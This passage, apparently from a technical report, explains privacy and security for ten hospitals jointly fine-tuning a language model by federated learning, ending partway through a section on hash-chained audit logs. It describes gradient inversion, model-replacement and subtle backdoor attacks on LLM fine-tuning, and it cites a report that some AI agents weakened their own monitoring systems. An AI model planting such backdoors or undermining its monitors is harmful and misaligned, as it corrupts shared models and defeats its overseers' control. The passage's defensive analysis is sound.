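Notes kept on the premises don't stay secret if the updates reveal their contents. A very simple model might predict a patient's risk by multiplying each measurement by a weight, then adding the results and a constant. If the loss is the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the corresponding measurement, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself.

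Suppose a hospital trains a model on one patient with a temperature of 39°C, a heart rate of 120 and a lactate level of 4, and the prediction is 0.5 too low. The gradients are −19.5, −60 and −2 for the weights and −0.5 for the constant. Anyone who divides the first three by the fourth recovers the patient's exact measurements. The learning rate scales all four numbers equally, so the same division works on the update.

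McMahan and colleagues noted a similar leak in their original paper. If a model represents text by the words it contains, the nonzero gradients show exactly which words the user typed. Language models can have this weakness too, because many store a separate row of weights for each token they read, and the gradient for a row is zero if its token never appears in the training text. With 100,000 notes, most common words will appear at every hospital, but a nonzero gradient could still reveal that a hospital's notes mention a rare disease.

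Larger networks mix their inputs together, so simple division no longer recovers them. In 2019, Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han of MIT showed that an attacker can often recover the inputs anyway. The attacker starts with a random image or text, calculates its gradient, and keeps adjusting the input until the gradient matches the one the participant sent. This method, called gradient inversion, works best when the participant took one training step on a few examples. An update that combines many steps on thousands of notes is much harder to invert, although McMahan and colleagues cautioned that attacks on summed gradients are still possible.

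Daly and colleagues also warn that a dishonest or compromised coordinator could infer private details from individual updates, so the hospitals should protect each update as carefully as the notes, at least until the coordinator combines it with others.

### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation gives the coordinator the sum of the updates but no single update. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. For three hospitals with the values 5, 3 and 4, it could work like this:

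| Hospital | Value | Masks | Sent to coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +7 (with B), +2 (with C) | 14 |
| B | 3 | −7 (with A), +6 (with C) | 2 |
| C | 4 | −2 (with A), −6 (with B) | −4 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator receives 14, 2 and −4, which reveal little individually but still add up to 12. Real systems use numbers that wrap round after a fixed limit, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range. Each pair of hospitals also agrees on just one short secret, from which both generate a mask for every weight. To get a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by *n_k* before masking it.

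The hospitals can still check the coordinator's arithmetic when the updates are masked. The coordinator can publish all the masked updates, and anyone can add them up. This creates extra traffic, since each hospital would have to download ten full-sized updates per round.

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* reports that Google launched an English typo-correction model trained with secure aggregation, with no change in quality. But the protection depends on which hospitals take part and how many. If only two take part, each can subtract its own update from the total and see the other's. With ten, the coordinator would need the help of the other nine to isolate one hospital's update.

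Hiding the updates also makes a malicious one harder to spot, a conflict that the next section takes up.

### Dropouts and invented participants

The masks cancel only if everyone's update arrives. If C loses its connection after agreeing on the masks, the coordinator receives 14 and 2, which add up to 16, but the true total for A and B is 8. The extra 8 comes from the masks that A and B shared with C, which are 2 and 6. A and B can reveal these masks so that the coordinator can subtract them.

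In a large group, some of the remaining participants might also drop out before they can help. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published a solution in 2017. At the start of the round, each participant uses Shamir's method to split its masking secret into shares, which it gives to the others. If a participant drops out, the others can rebuild its secret and remove its masks, as long as enough of them combine their shares.

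This creates a new risk if C's message is only late. Once the coordinator knows C's masks, it can take the late −4, add back 2 and 6, and learn that C's value is 4. A dishonest coordinator could also pretend that C had dropped out. To prevent this, each participant adds a second, personal mask and splits that into shares as well. The others then help the coordinator remove either the shared masks of a participant that dropped out or the personal mask of one that stayed. They must never do both for the same participant.

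A coordinator can defeat the scheme by inventing participants. Suppose it puts hospital A in a group with two fake hospitals that both submit 0. The masks still cancel, and the total is 5, which is A's value. This is a Sybil attack, which Daly and colleagues describe as an open problem for secure aggregation at scale. Google's keyboard system checks that phones are genuine, but Google runs that check, so it guards better against fake phones from outsiders than against fake phones Google creates itself.

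Ten hospitals can deal with this problem much more easily. They can exchange public keys in person or through an authority that the coordinator doesn't control, and each hospital's software can refuse to join a round without the nine keys it expects. They would have to agree in advance how many may be missing. With a minimum of eight, for example, a round can finish even if two hospitals fail, and each update is still hidden among seven others.

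### What differential privacy adds

Secure aggregation protects the updates, but the finished model can still memorise a patient's details. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the model. It requires that, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible models,

P(model from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e^ε* · P(model from *D′* is in *S*) + *δ*

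A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. With *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, including a patient's data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely.

The training software first clips each person's contribution, scaling it down to a size limit if it is larger. With a limit of 1, the contribution (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The software then adds random noise in proportion to the limit, enough to hide whether any one person took part.

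Google had trained more than thirty Gboard language models with formal privacy guarantees by 2024. Daly and colleagues give values of *ε* from 0.994 to 13.69, with *δ* at 10⁻¹⁰. The strength of the guarantee varies greatly over that range, as the factor *e^ε* rises from about 2.7 to about 880,000. The formula sets a worst-case limit and the actual leakage may be far lower, but a buyer should ask for the value of *ε* instead of accepting "differentially private" as a description.

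The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the number of participants. If each participant's clipped update has a maximum length of 1 and the coordinator adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each weight's total, the noise in the average is 0.001 per weight for 1,000 phones and 0.1 for ten hospitals. The hospitals therefore can't expect to hide an entire hospital's contribution without ruining the model. They can aim to hide individual patients instead, by clipping and adding noise during local training, as GovTech recommends. If a patient has several notes, a single clipping limit has to apply to all of them together.

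With enough users, the loss in quality can be small. Google reported almost no change in quality when it switched its US English next-word model to differential privacy, but it had first trained the model on public web text and tuned the settings. It also found that good quality and strong privacy are hard to combine when the population is small. Predicting the next word on a keyboard is easier than writing about rare diseases, where the useful examples come from a few patients and are the ones noise is most likely to hide.

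The hospitals also have to decide who adds the noise. A central coordinator can add it once, but every hospital has to trust the coordinator to do it. If each hospital instead adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the total has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Secure aggregation allows a compromise: each hospital adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.32, and the total comes to 1. The guarantee then depends on the other hospitals adding their share, because the total noise is too small if they don't. Daly and colleagues say a notable gap in model quality remains between central and distributed noise.

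### Four terabytes of updates

The hospitals' model has a billion parameters, which take up 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. With ten hospitals, 100 rounds and traffic in both directions, the total is

2 GB × 10 × 100 × 2 = 4,000 GB, or 4 terabytes.

If each hospital has a connection of 100 megabits per second and the coordinator has one of 1 gigabit, the transfers in each round take 160 seconds in each direction, or about nine hours over 100 rounds. The training itself may take less time, since each hospital handles only 3,000 notes per round, which a B200 could process in about 16 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The hospitals would do better with fewer, longer rounds, and ten rounds would transfer only 400 gigabytes. However, the hospitals' models drift apart between exchanges, which limits how long each round can be.

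Adapters can reduce traffic by a larger factor. In LoRA, a common method, the hospitals freeze the original weights and, for each large matrix, train two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, while a 2,048 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 2,048 matrix have 32,768 in total, or 128 times fewer. If the number of trained weights fell by that factor across the whole model, traffic would fall from 4 terabytes to about 31 gigabytes, plus one initial download of the original model. The hospitals would also add privacy noise to far fewer weights.

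Adapters restrict what the model can learn, and averaging their matrices separately doesn't generally give the average change. Suppose one hospital's two matrices are the numbers 1 and 4, with a product of 4, and another's are 3 and 2, with a product of 6. The average change should be 5, but if the coordinator averages the matrices separately, it gets 2 and 3, whose product is 6. Adapters also don't solve the problem for phones, where Daly and colleagues say models with billions of parameters remain out of reach.

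The other option is to compress the updates. Lidin and colleagues divide each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest in each block. Each number takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full 32-bit precision, a 146-fold reduction. Participants keep what they left out and add most of it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

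For the hospitals, a compressed upload would be about 27 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes. If every hospital downloaded the other nine updates, as in Covenant-72B, the total for 100 rounds would be about 270 gigabytes. But this kind of compression is hard to combine with secure aggregation. Each hospital picks different positions, so the masks don't cancel when the updates are added, and the positions may reveal something about the notes. Masked numbers also look random, so they can't be compressed afterwards. Adapters are probably the better choice here because every hospital sends values for the same small set of weights, which avoids these problems.

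### When the hospitals' patients differ

Training on a children's hospital's data and training on a cancer centre's data will move the model's weights towards different values. A model with one weight, *w*, shows how this can lead to the wrong answer. Hospital A's loss is ½*w*², which is lowest at 0. Hospital B's is 1½(*w* − 10)², which is lowest at 10 and three times as steep at the same distance from its minimum. If both hospitals count equally, the best shared value of *w* is 7.5.

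| Local steps per round (learning rate 0.1) | Value after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 6.0 |
| Until each hospital reaches its own best value | 5.0 |

With long rounds, each hospital gets close to the value that minimizes its own loss, and the average no longer reflects that B's loss is steeper. Running more rounds doesn't correct this. The hospitals can shorten the rounds, which increases traffic, or lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows training.

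McMahan and colleagues reported that federated averaging worked well on uneven data in their experiments, though the models were small by today's standards. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, with 5 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, once centrally and once with eight groups of chips that worked independently and exchanged part of the model at each step. On text tasks, the average score was 70.1 for central training and 69.8 for the separate groups. On image tasks, the averages were 58.7 and 58.8. Their largest model, with 9 billion parameters, also matched central training.

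Epoch AI's estimate is less favourable. Using earlier DiLoCo experiments, Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight is equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates to a factor of six for 10,000 groups. The two findings may be compatible, since a model trained with computing power cut by a factor of 1.5 can still score almost as well on a benchmark.

Both are close to a best case for the hospitals. Douillard and colleagues gave every group a share of the same mixture of text and images, so their result measures how much infrequent exchanges degrade the model, but not how much differences between the hospitals' patients do. The hospitals will have to measure that themselves. They can't pool the real notes for a central comparison, but they can divide a public medical dataset by specialty and train on it both centrally and with the parts kept separate.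 GovTech also recommends comparing the shared model with ones that participants train alone. A hospital has little reason to send updates if its own model works just as well.

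## Limiting what a dishonest participant can do

One of the ten hospitals can outweigh the other nine, even though each counts for a tenth of the average, because nothing limits the size of an update. Suppose that, for one of the model's weights, nine hospitals send updates that average 1 and the tenth sends −20. The mean is (9 − 20) / 10 = −1.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction. The tenth hospital's staff may be innocent, since an intruder who controls its training server can do the same thing.

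Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that every weighted average has this weakness. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may behave in any way.) A participant that knows the other updates can choose the result exactly. If the other nine updates sum to 9, the tenth hospital can make the mean −5 by sending 10 × (−5) − 9 = −59.

An attacker can replace the whole model in the same way. Late in training, honest updates are small, so if a weight is 5, the other nine hospitals will return values close to 5. An attacker who wants 5.3 returns 8, and the average is (45 + 8) / 10 = 5.3. In 2018, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method, called model replacement, to plant backdoors. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that the method needs only one malicious participant.

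A hospital can also gain influence over the model by overstating how many notes it has, because federated averaging gives more weight to larger datasets. If the other hospitals have 900,000 notes in total, a hospital that claims 900,000 instead of its actual 100,000 gets half the total weight. The coordinator should compare each claim with the hospital's signed dataset record and set a maximum count.

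### Rules that resist extreme updates

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a few extreme updates. For each weight, the coordinator can take the median of the participants' values, or use a trimmed mean, which drops an equal number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The coordinator can also clip each update to a maximum length, as in differential privacy, and average the results.

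Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates instead of single weights. If at most *f* of *n* participants are dishonest, each update gets the score

score(*i*) = Σ ‖*u_i* − *u_j*‖²

where the sum covers the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *u_i*. Krum uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

Suppose the nine honest hospitals send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and so on up to 1.4. The table shows the result of each rule when the tenth hospital sends −20 and when it sends 0.6, which looks like an honest value. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and Krum is set to allow for one dishonest hospital.

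| Rule | Tenth sends −20 | Tenth sends 0.6 | Dishonest hospitals tolerated, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4, if it drops four values from each end |
| Clipping to size 2 | 0.7 | 0.96 | No fixed number |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.9 | 3 |

The median and trimmed mean tolerate any dishonest minority. Krum requires 2*f* + 2 < *n*, where *f* is the number of dishonest participants and *n* is the total, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes an adapted version that tolerates any minority. Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean, tolerates at most (*n* − 3) / 4, which is one hospital when there are ten. With clipping, the harm grows with each dishonest hospital. Four of them sending −2 would bring the mean to (6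 − 8) / 10 = −0.2. Real systems clip the length of the whole update, so an attacker can also concentrate the permitted length on a few weights.

A method that tolerates attackers can still give the wrong answer. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two dishonest ones send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which an honest participant sent, but the mean of the honest values is 0.1, so the model would move in the wrong direction even though most participants are honest.

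### Small changes in every round

The value 0.6 in the table passes every rule because an honest hospital also sent it. In most cases it moves the result by only a few hundredths, but an attacker can push each weight in the same direction every round, whereas differences among honest hospitals partly cancel out.

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) calculates how far an attacker can shift the median of the values participants send for each weight. The attacker uses the data of the participants it controls to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values. If 24 of 50 participants are dishonest, the attacker needs two honest values beyond the false one to make a majority of 26. In a normal distribution, the top two of 50 values lie about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all 24 send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, their value will probably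 become the median.

If *m* of *n* participants are dishonest, the attacker needs *s* = ⌊*n*/2 + 1⌋ − *m* honest values to lie farther from the mean than its own. It therefore sets its distance from the mean so that a share (*n* − *s*) / *n* of a normal distribution falls below its value. With three dishonest hospitals out of ten, that distance is about half a standard deviation. With one, it is zero, so this attack can do little against the median in a small group with a single dishonest member.

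Krum is easier to manipulate. An honest update differs from the mean by about one standard deviation, *σ*, on each of *d* weights, so the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2*dσ*². If a dishonest update lies *z* standard deviations from the mean on every weight, its squared distance from an honest one is about (1 + *z*²)*dσ*². When *z* is below 1, the dishonest update is closer to the honest updates than they are to one another, so Krum will tend to choose it even if only one participant is dishonest.

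Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on a small image classifier with 51 participants. In one test, a fifth of them tried to reduce accuracy. In another, 24% tried to plant a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. Without an attack, accuracy was 59.6%.

| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy, first test | Backdoor success, second test | Normal accuracy, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
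| Average | 28% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% | 52.5% |

The plain average did best because it diluted the false values with all the honest ones, while the robust rules discarded many honest updates. A rule designed for extreme updates can therefore make a subtle attack more damaging. This result doesn't justify returning to averaging, because a larger change on a simpler task gave the attackers 100% backdoor success against it.

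### When an honest hospital looks like an attacker

The children's hospital's updates will differ from the others' for good reasons, but a robust rule can't distinguish these differences from dishonesty. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 and the children's hospital sends 1. If the children's hospital is dishonest, all the honest hospitals agree on 0, so the rule should return 0. If instead the children's hospital is honest and one of the nine zeros is false, the honest mean is 1/9, and a rule that returns 0 gives the children's hospital's update no weight.

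Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no rule can avoid this problem. Whatever rule the coordinator uses, there are cases in which

(distance from the honest mean)² ≥ *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) × (variance of the honest updates)

In the example, the squared error is 1/81 and the variance is 8/81, so their ratio is exactly the limit of 1/8 for one dishonest hospital in ten. The unavoidable worst-case error is 0.35 standard deviations with one dishonest hospital, 0.87 with three and 1.41 with four. An attacker can therefore cause a larger error when the hospitals' patients differ more.

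Results that assume similar data are more encouraging. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) shows that the trimmed mean's error is roughly proportional to

*α* / √*N* + 1 / √(*Nn*)

where *α* is the dishonest share and each of *n* participants has *N* examples. For one dishonest hospital in ten with 100,000 notes each, the terms are about 0.0003 and 0.001, so the dishonest hospital adds less error than ordinary sampling does. But this holds only if every hospital draws its notes from the same distribution. When the patients really differ, collecting more notes doesn't bring the updates together.

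Some rules for combining updates lower accuracy even without an attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) compared several rules on images divided unevenly among 1,000 participants. Accuracy was 86.6% with averaging, clipping or the trimmed mean, 84.2% with the median, 81.1% with Bulyan and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates instead of using one, reached 86.2%. Krum is a poor choice for the hospitals because each round would reflect only one hospital's patients.

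### How serious is the threat?

Early attacks made federated learning look almost impossible to defend. They included Bagdasaryan's model replacement, the small changes of Baruch and colleagues, and attacks that Minghong Fang and colleagues designed for each robust rule, which push the weights in the opposite direction to the honest average as far as the rule allows. Shejwalkar and colleagues object that earlier work on attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy typically assumed 50 to 100 participants, with 20% to 50% of them dishonest. In an app with a billion users, such as Google's keyboard, an attacker would have to control 250 million phones to reach 25%.

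They estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1% of phones, or take full control of up to 0.01%. Out of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000. They estimate that a device an attacker can modify costs about $25, so 100,000 would cost about $2.5 million, before paying engineers to keep up with changes to the app. An attacker with that much access could probably make more money from bank fraud.

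In the paper's tests, 0.1% of participants with poisoned data reduced accuracy under plain averaging by no more than 2 percentage points. When an attacker fully controlled 0.01% of participants, accuracy on one handwriting dataset fell from 83.4% to 73.4% under plain averaging, although the paper describes this method as highly robust. With robust aggregation rules, the loss was below 1% in most settings, even with 1% of participants dishonest. Simple clipping worked about as well as more elaborate rules, and limiting each participant's dataset size defended effectively against poisoned data.

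These findings cover attacks that reduce overall accuracy. A backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so the small losses do not show that backdoors fail. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested six backdoor attacks under similarly realistic conditions. They used plain averaging with 100 participants, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and ten picked at random each round. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. On tables of hospital and shopping records, most were weak or unreliable, and one succeeded only at a setting where normal accuracy collapsed, which operators would notice.

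Random selection explains much of the difference. To get at least four malicious participants among the ten picked in almost every round, an attacker has to control about 70 of the 100. A given participant has only a one in 100,000 chance of being picked five rounds in a row.

The hospitals get no such protection, because all ten take part in every round and a single dishonest one is 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues found poisoned data completely ineffective at lowering accuracy in groups of institutions such as banks or hospitals. They also judge that these institutions are unlikely to send manipulated updates, because they have contracts and professionally maintained software, but their experiments don't establish this. An intruder would need to get into only one of the ten hospitals.

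### Evidence from language models

Studies of federated fine-tuning mostly assume many attackers. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters each. They used ten participants, as in the hospital project, and made up to four of them malicious. *SafeLM* (2026) tested a fixed trigger and reports results with up to 20% of participants dishonest.

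| Study | Dishonest share | Rule | Backdoor success | Effect on normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Up to 40% | Average | 44% to 92% | Text quality very poor |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Up to 40% | FLAME and FreqFed, two earlier defences | 49% to 94% | Text quality very poor |
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Up to 40% | FedGraph | 0% | Better, but still poor |
| *SafeLM* | Up to 20% | Average | 91.3% | 98.2% accuracy |
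| *SafeLM* | Up to 20% | Krum | 23.4% | 97.5% accuracy |
| *SafeLM* | Up to 20% | *SafeLM*'s own defence, which uses a median filter | 6.8% | 98.0% accuracy |

(The figures from Chen, Xu and colleagues are for Meta's LLaMA-2 model and a backdoor that makes it respond negatively.)

FedGraph looks for updates that are too similar to one another. Honest participants send varied updates because their data differ, while attackers with a shared goal tend to send similar ones. FedGraph links any two updates whose directions have a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. It measures each participant's position in this network and excludes those that don't fit the majority pattern. In tests with the negative-response backdoor, it caught 95.5% of malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of honest ones. FLAME and FreqFed caught fewer than a quarter of the malicious updates and rejected about half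 of the honest ones.

The hospitals shouldn't rely on these figures. The model trained with plain averaging had a perplexity of about 256,000 and the one trained with FedGraph had 353, whereas a working language model's is usually well below 100. The defence may behave differently on a model that works. The abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10%, but the full results include a rate of 21% for an attack meant to make the model answer harmful requests. When the participants' data differed most, FedGraph caught only 56% of malicious updates in one attack and rejected 15% of honest ones.

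FedGraph's method also depends on attackers resembling one another, which isn't possible when there is only one. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack on classifiers in which the malicious participants don't coordinate. The attack did more damage as the share of malicious participants rose from 1% to 30%.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious participants can teach a shared model to refuse questions about a chosen topic. The model refused more often as the share of malicious participants increased from 1% to 20%. Such a model might refuse to discuss the symptoms of one group of patients while scoring normally on general tests.

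Privacy noise can block a backdoor, but it badly degrades the model when the group is small. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that differential privacy with *ε* = 3 stopped all five attacks they tried but also made the model produce nonsense.

### Robust rules need to see the updates

With secure aggregation, the coordinator sees only the sum of the updates. In the opening example, the coordinator would learn that the ten values add up to −11. It might suspect an attack, but it could not tell which hospital sent −20 or calculate the median. Each hospital could clip its own update before masking it, but a dishonest one would skip that step.

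Research on backdoor defences often avoids this conflict by assuming a trustworthy coordinator. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, lets the coordinator see every unencoded update in full. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list, seven offer secure aggregation and three offer Krum or a similar rule. Only IBM's platform and Flower offer both, and the list doesn't show whether users can combine them.

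The hospitals could compromise by forming groups of three, three and four. The coordinator would see each group's masked total and take the median of the three group averages. If one hospital in a group of three sends −20 and all the others send about 1, its group's average is about −6, but the median is still about 1. However, two dishonest hospitals in different groups could defeat this, and each update would be hidden among only two or three others instead of nine.

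### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Each hospital could use one to prove that its masked update is no longer than the agreed limit. RoFL, by Hidde Lycklama and colleagues, and EIFFeL, by Amrita Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, build such checks into secure aggregation. ACORN, a later system, also has participants prove limits on their updates.

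One approach starts with a commitment, a value that fixes a number without revealing it. To commit to *u*, the hospital chooses a random *r* and publishes

*C* = *gᵘ* · *hʳ*

where *g* and *h* are public values in a suitable mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the product of all ten commits to the sum of the updates. The coordinator can check that the sum it calculated matches the commitments, and each hospital proves separately that the number in its own commitment is within the limit. A hospital therefore can't prove that one update is small and send another.

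This enforces clipping, which examines only one update at a time. Proving that a value survives a median or Krum is harder because the result depends on everyone else's updates. A proof of size also doesn't show whether an update is malicious. With a limit of 2, the tenth hospital can no longer send −20, but it can send −2 and bring the mean down to 0.7. The small changes that Baruch and colleagues describe would easily fall within the limit.

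If each weight in a large model needs its own 32-byte commitment, the commitments for a billion weights take 32 gigabytes per hospital per round, compared with 2 gigabytes for the update. Adapters that cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 128 would reduce the commitments to about 250 megabytes. Many such schemes also use elliptic curves, so the hospitals should check whether the schemes will need replacing.

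### Combining updates inside protected hardware

The coordinator could instead run the robust rule inside a TEE. The hospitals check the TEE's attestation, encrypt their updates so that only the approved program can read them, and receive only the combined model. The program can use any rule because it works on decrypted updates. Ten updates of 2 gigabytes each fit easily in a server's memory, and even Krum, which compares every pair of updates, needs only 45 comparisons.

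Running the trimmed mean inside a TEE is probably the most practical way for the hospitals to combine it with secrecy. They would have to trust the hardware and whoever has physical access to it, with the weaknesses described earlier. But if the TEE fails, the attacker gets the updates, not the notes, which is less serious than a failure in a machine that holds all million notes. Using a TEE doesn't make the trimmed mean any better at detecting subtle attacks.

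*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) mentions another option, an earlier system called CrowdGuard, in which each participant uses a TEE to test the others' models on its own data. These tests could show the hospitals that a model works at one site but fails on other hospitals' patients. They would miss a backdoor unless some hospital's notes happened to contain the trigger.

### Recording every training step

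VerifiableFL checks how each hospital produced its update instead of evaluating the update itself. It runs each step in an "exclave", a protected area that stops the machine's operator from changing the program or data. The exclave doesn't try to keep them secret, because the hospital can already read its own notes. It also holds no secret keys, so malicious software that reads its memory can't use what it finds to forge a record. The key that signs the records stays in a separate security processor.

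After each step, the exclave produces a signed record with hashes of the inputs, the program and the output. For local training, the inputs are the shared model and the Merkle root of the hospital's dataset, and the output is the new local model. Other records cover adding privacy noise, combining the updates and producing the next shared model. Each participant also signs its records with a long-term key, so an auditor can tell who is responsible for a problem.

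The auditor connects the records by matching the output hash of one step with the input hash of the next:

| What a participant does | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the training program | A program hash that is not on the approved list |
| Alters an update on its way to the coordinator | An input that matches no recorded output |
| Skips the privacy noise | A link from training straight to combination |
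| Leaves out one hospital's update | A missing link from that hospital |
| Changes its dataset between rounds | A different dataset root |
| Skips the agreed data cleaning | A dataset root with no matching cleaning record |

These checks rule out both the −20 and the carefully calculated small change, unless the approved program produces them from the recorded notes. An attacker can still poison the notes before the hospital commits to them. Poisoning the notes gives the attacker less power to damage the whole model, because training on them can't produce every update the attacker might want. Backdoors are still a danger, because the 1,000 or so poisoned examples that Pallakonda and colleagues needed would pass every check in the table.

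Guo and colleagues measured the overhead of VerifiableFL with four participants on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It slowed training by 7% to 10% for five models, the largest of which was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. Ordinary confidential virtual machines slowed the same models by about 2% to 6%. LeNet, a very small image model, trained 29% more slowly because its training takes so little time that the fixed overhead is a larger share of the total. Signing a record took 3 milliseconds and hashing a gigabyte took about 0.7 seconds, so hashing each 2-gigabyte update would take about 1.4 seconds. Moving the model between exclaves is likely to slow the hospitals more, since their model is seven times the size of GPT-2.

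The security of the full design has not been tested on real hardware. The design needs a small change to AMD's firmware, but AMD doesn't let outsiders install modified firmware, so the researchers used a software stand-in for the security processor. The stand-in runs inside the virtual machine, which the design is meant to avoid. Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the software but doesn't tamper with the hardware. But a dishonest hospital has the server in its own building, where it could use a physical attack such as Battering RAM to defeat AMD's attestation.

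Attested training could also remove much of the conflict with secure aggregation. The approved program at each hospital would clip the update and then mask it, and the signed record would show that it did both. The coordinator could then enforce the size limit without seeing any unmasked update. It should check the records before combining the updates, because an audit after training would only reveal the damage.

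### Counting real participants

The methods in this section tolerate dishonest participants only up to a certain share of the total, so an attacker who can register fake participants can exceed that limit. If anyone could join the ten hospitals' project, an attacker could register eleven fake hospitals and control a majority of the 21 participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that real systems already block such attacks. They argue that a company that can't keep out millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it uses federated learning.

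The hospitals can keep a fixed list of members and require existing members to approve any addition. Daly and colleagues set a goal for future systems in which participants and the coordinator check each other's software through attestation and each other's identity through certificates, ideally from an independent issuer. The hospitals need both checks because an attacker can own an attested machine and a certified hospital can run altered software.

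They should also count independent organisations rather than participant names. If three hospitals share an IT department, one stolen administrator account produces three dishonest participants, the most that Krum tolerates out of ten. A supplier that maintains the training software at six hospitals could defeat every rule in the first table.

### What each hospital's records can show

Each hospital should record the model it received, its dataset root, the program version, the number of notes, and the length and hash of its update. These records make some lies easy to find, such as a claim of 900,000 notes from a hospital whose signed dataset has 100,000.

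They can also expose a patient attacker whose updates look normal in every round. Suppose an honest hospital's updates vary randomly around the group average by one standard deviation on some measure. Over 100 rounds, most of that variation cancels out, so the hospital's average deviation should be about 0.1 standard deviations. A hospital that is always half a standard deviation too low will have an average deviation five times as large. The children's hospital may stand out just as clearly, so a consistent difference should lead to a review of the hospital's notes and software rather than automatic exclusion.

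With secure aggregation, nobody else can make this comparison during training. Each hospital could keep its own updates, which would take 200 gigabytes for 100 rounds, and give the others only the hashes. In a dispute, an auditor could ask for the updates and check them against the hashes. The hospital could refuse, but if it substituted cleaner updates, they wouldn't match the hashes.

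## Keeping an audit log that cannot be quietly changed

A hospital's hashes and records prove little in a dispute if its staff could have rewritten them. The ten hospitals need a log that reveals later edits, even those made by the person who runs it.

### What to record

The log should let an investigator reconstruct the training run and find out who could have interfered with it. For the hospitals, that means recording at least the following:

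| Record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| Every read, change and export of data, with the account used | Who had the chance to copy or alter notes |
| File hashes and dataset roots | Whether training used the approved notes |
| Hashes of the base model, code, settings and libraries | Which software produced the result |
| Random seeds and the order of the notes | What the model saw at each step |
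| The hash of each checkpoint | Whether the weights changed between saving and loading |
| Key releases, with the attestation report | Which machines could decrypt the notes |
| Approvals and overrides | Who accepted a dataset, or let a run continue after a failed check |

The log needs separate entries for reads because copying a file doesn't change its hash. If an employee copies 100,000 notes, no signature or Merkle root will show it.

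The hospitals also start from a public language model that someone else trained. The NSA and its partners want the developers of such models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. The hospitals can log that certification beside the model's hash, but it does not cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

An entry for a saved checkpoint might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

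| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 2,417 |
| Time | 9 March, 14:32:07 UTC |
| Account | Training job 3 |
| Action | Saved checkpoint 12 |
| Dataset root | 7c1e…a90b |
| Code; settings | 41d8…03fe; e6b2…5c77 |
| Random seed; notes processed so far | 8841; 1,200,000 |
| Previous checkpoint | b05a…92d1 |
| New checkpoint | 3f9c…e814 |
| Approval | Entry 2,102, two officers |
| Signature | Made with the training job's key |

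The training job sends each log entry to a separate machine, where its account can add entries but not delete them. Different people should run the two machines, so that an administrator who tampers with the training can't also alter the log. Software agents that run experiments shouldn't control the log either, since OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the systems monitoring them.

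### Linking each entry to the one before

Restricting accounts doesn't stop the log's own administrator. The simplest way to expose an edit is a hash chain, in which each entry gets a link that depends on everything before it:

*h_i* = *H*( *h_{i−1}* ‖ *e_i* )

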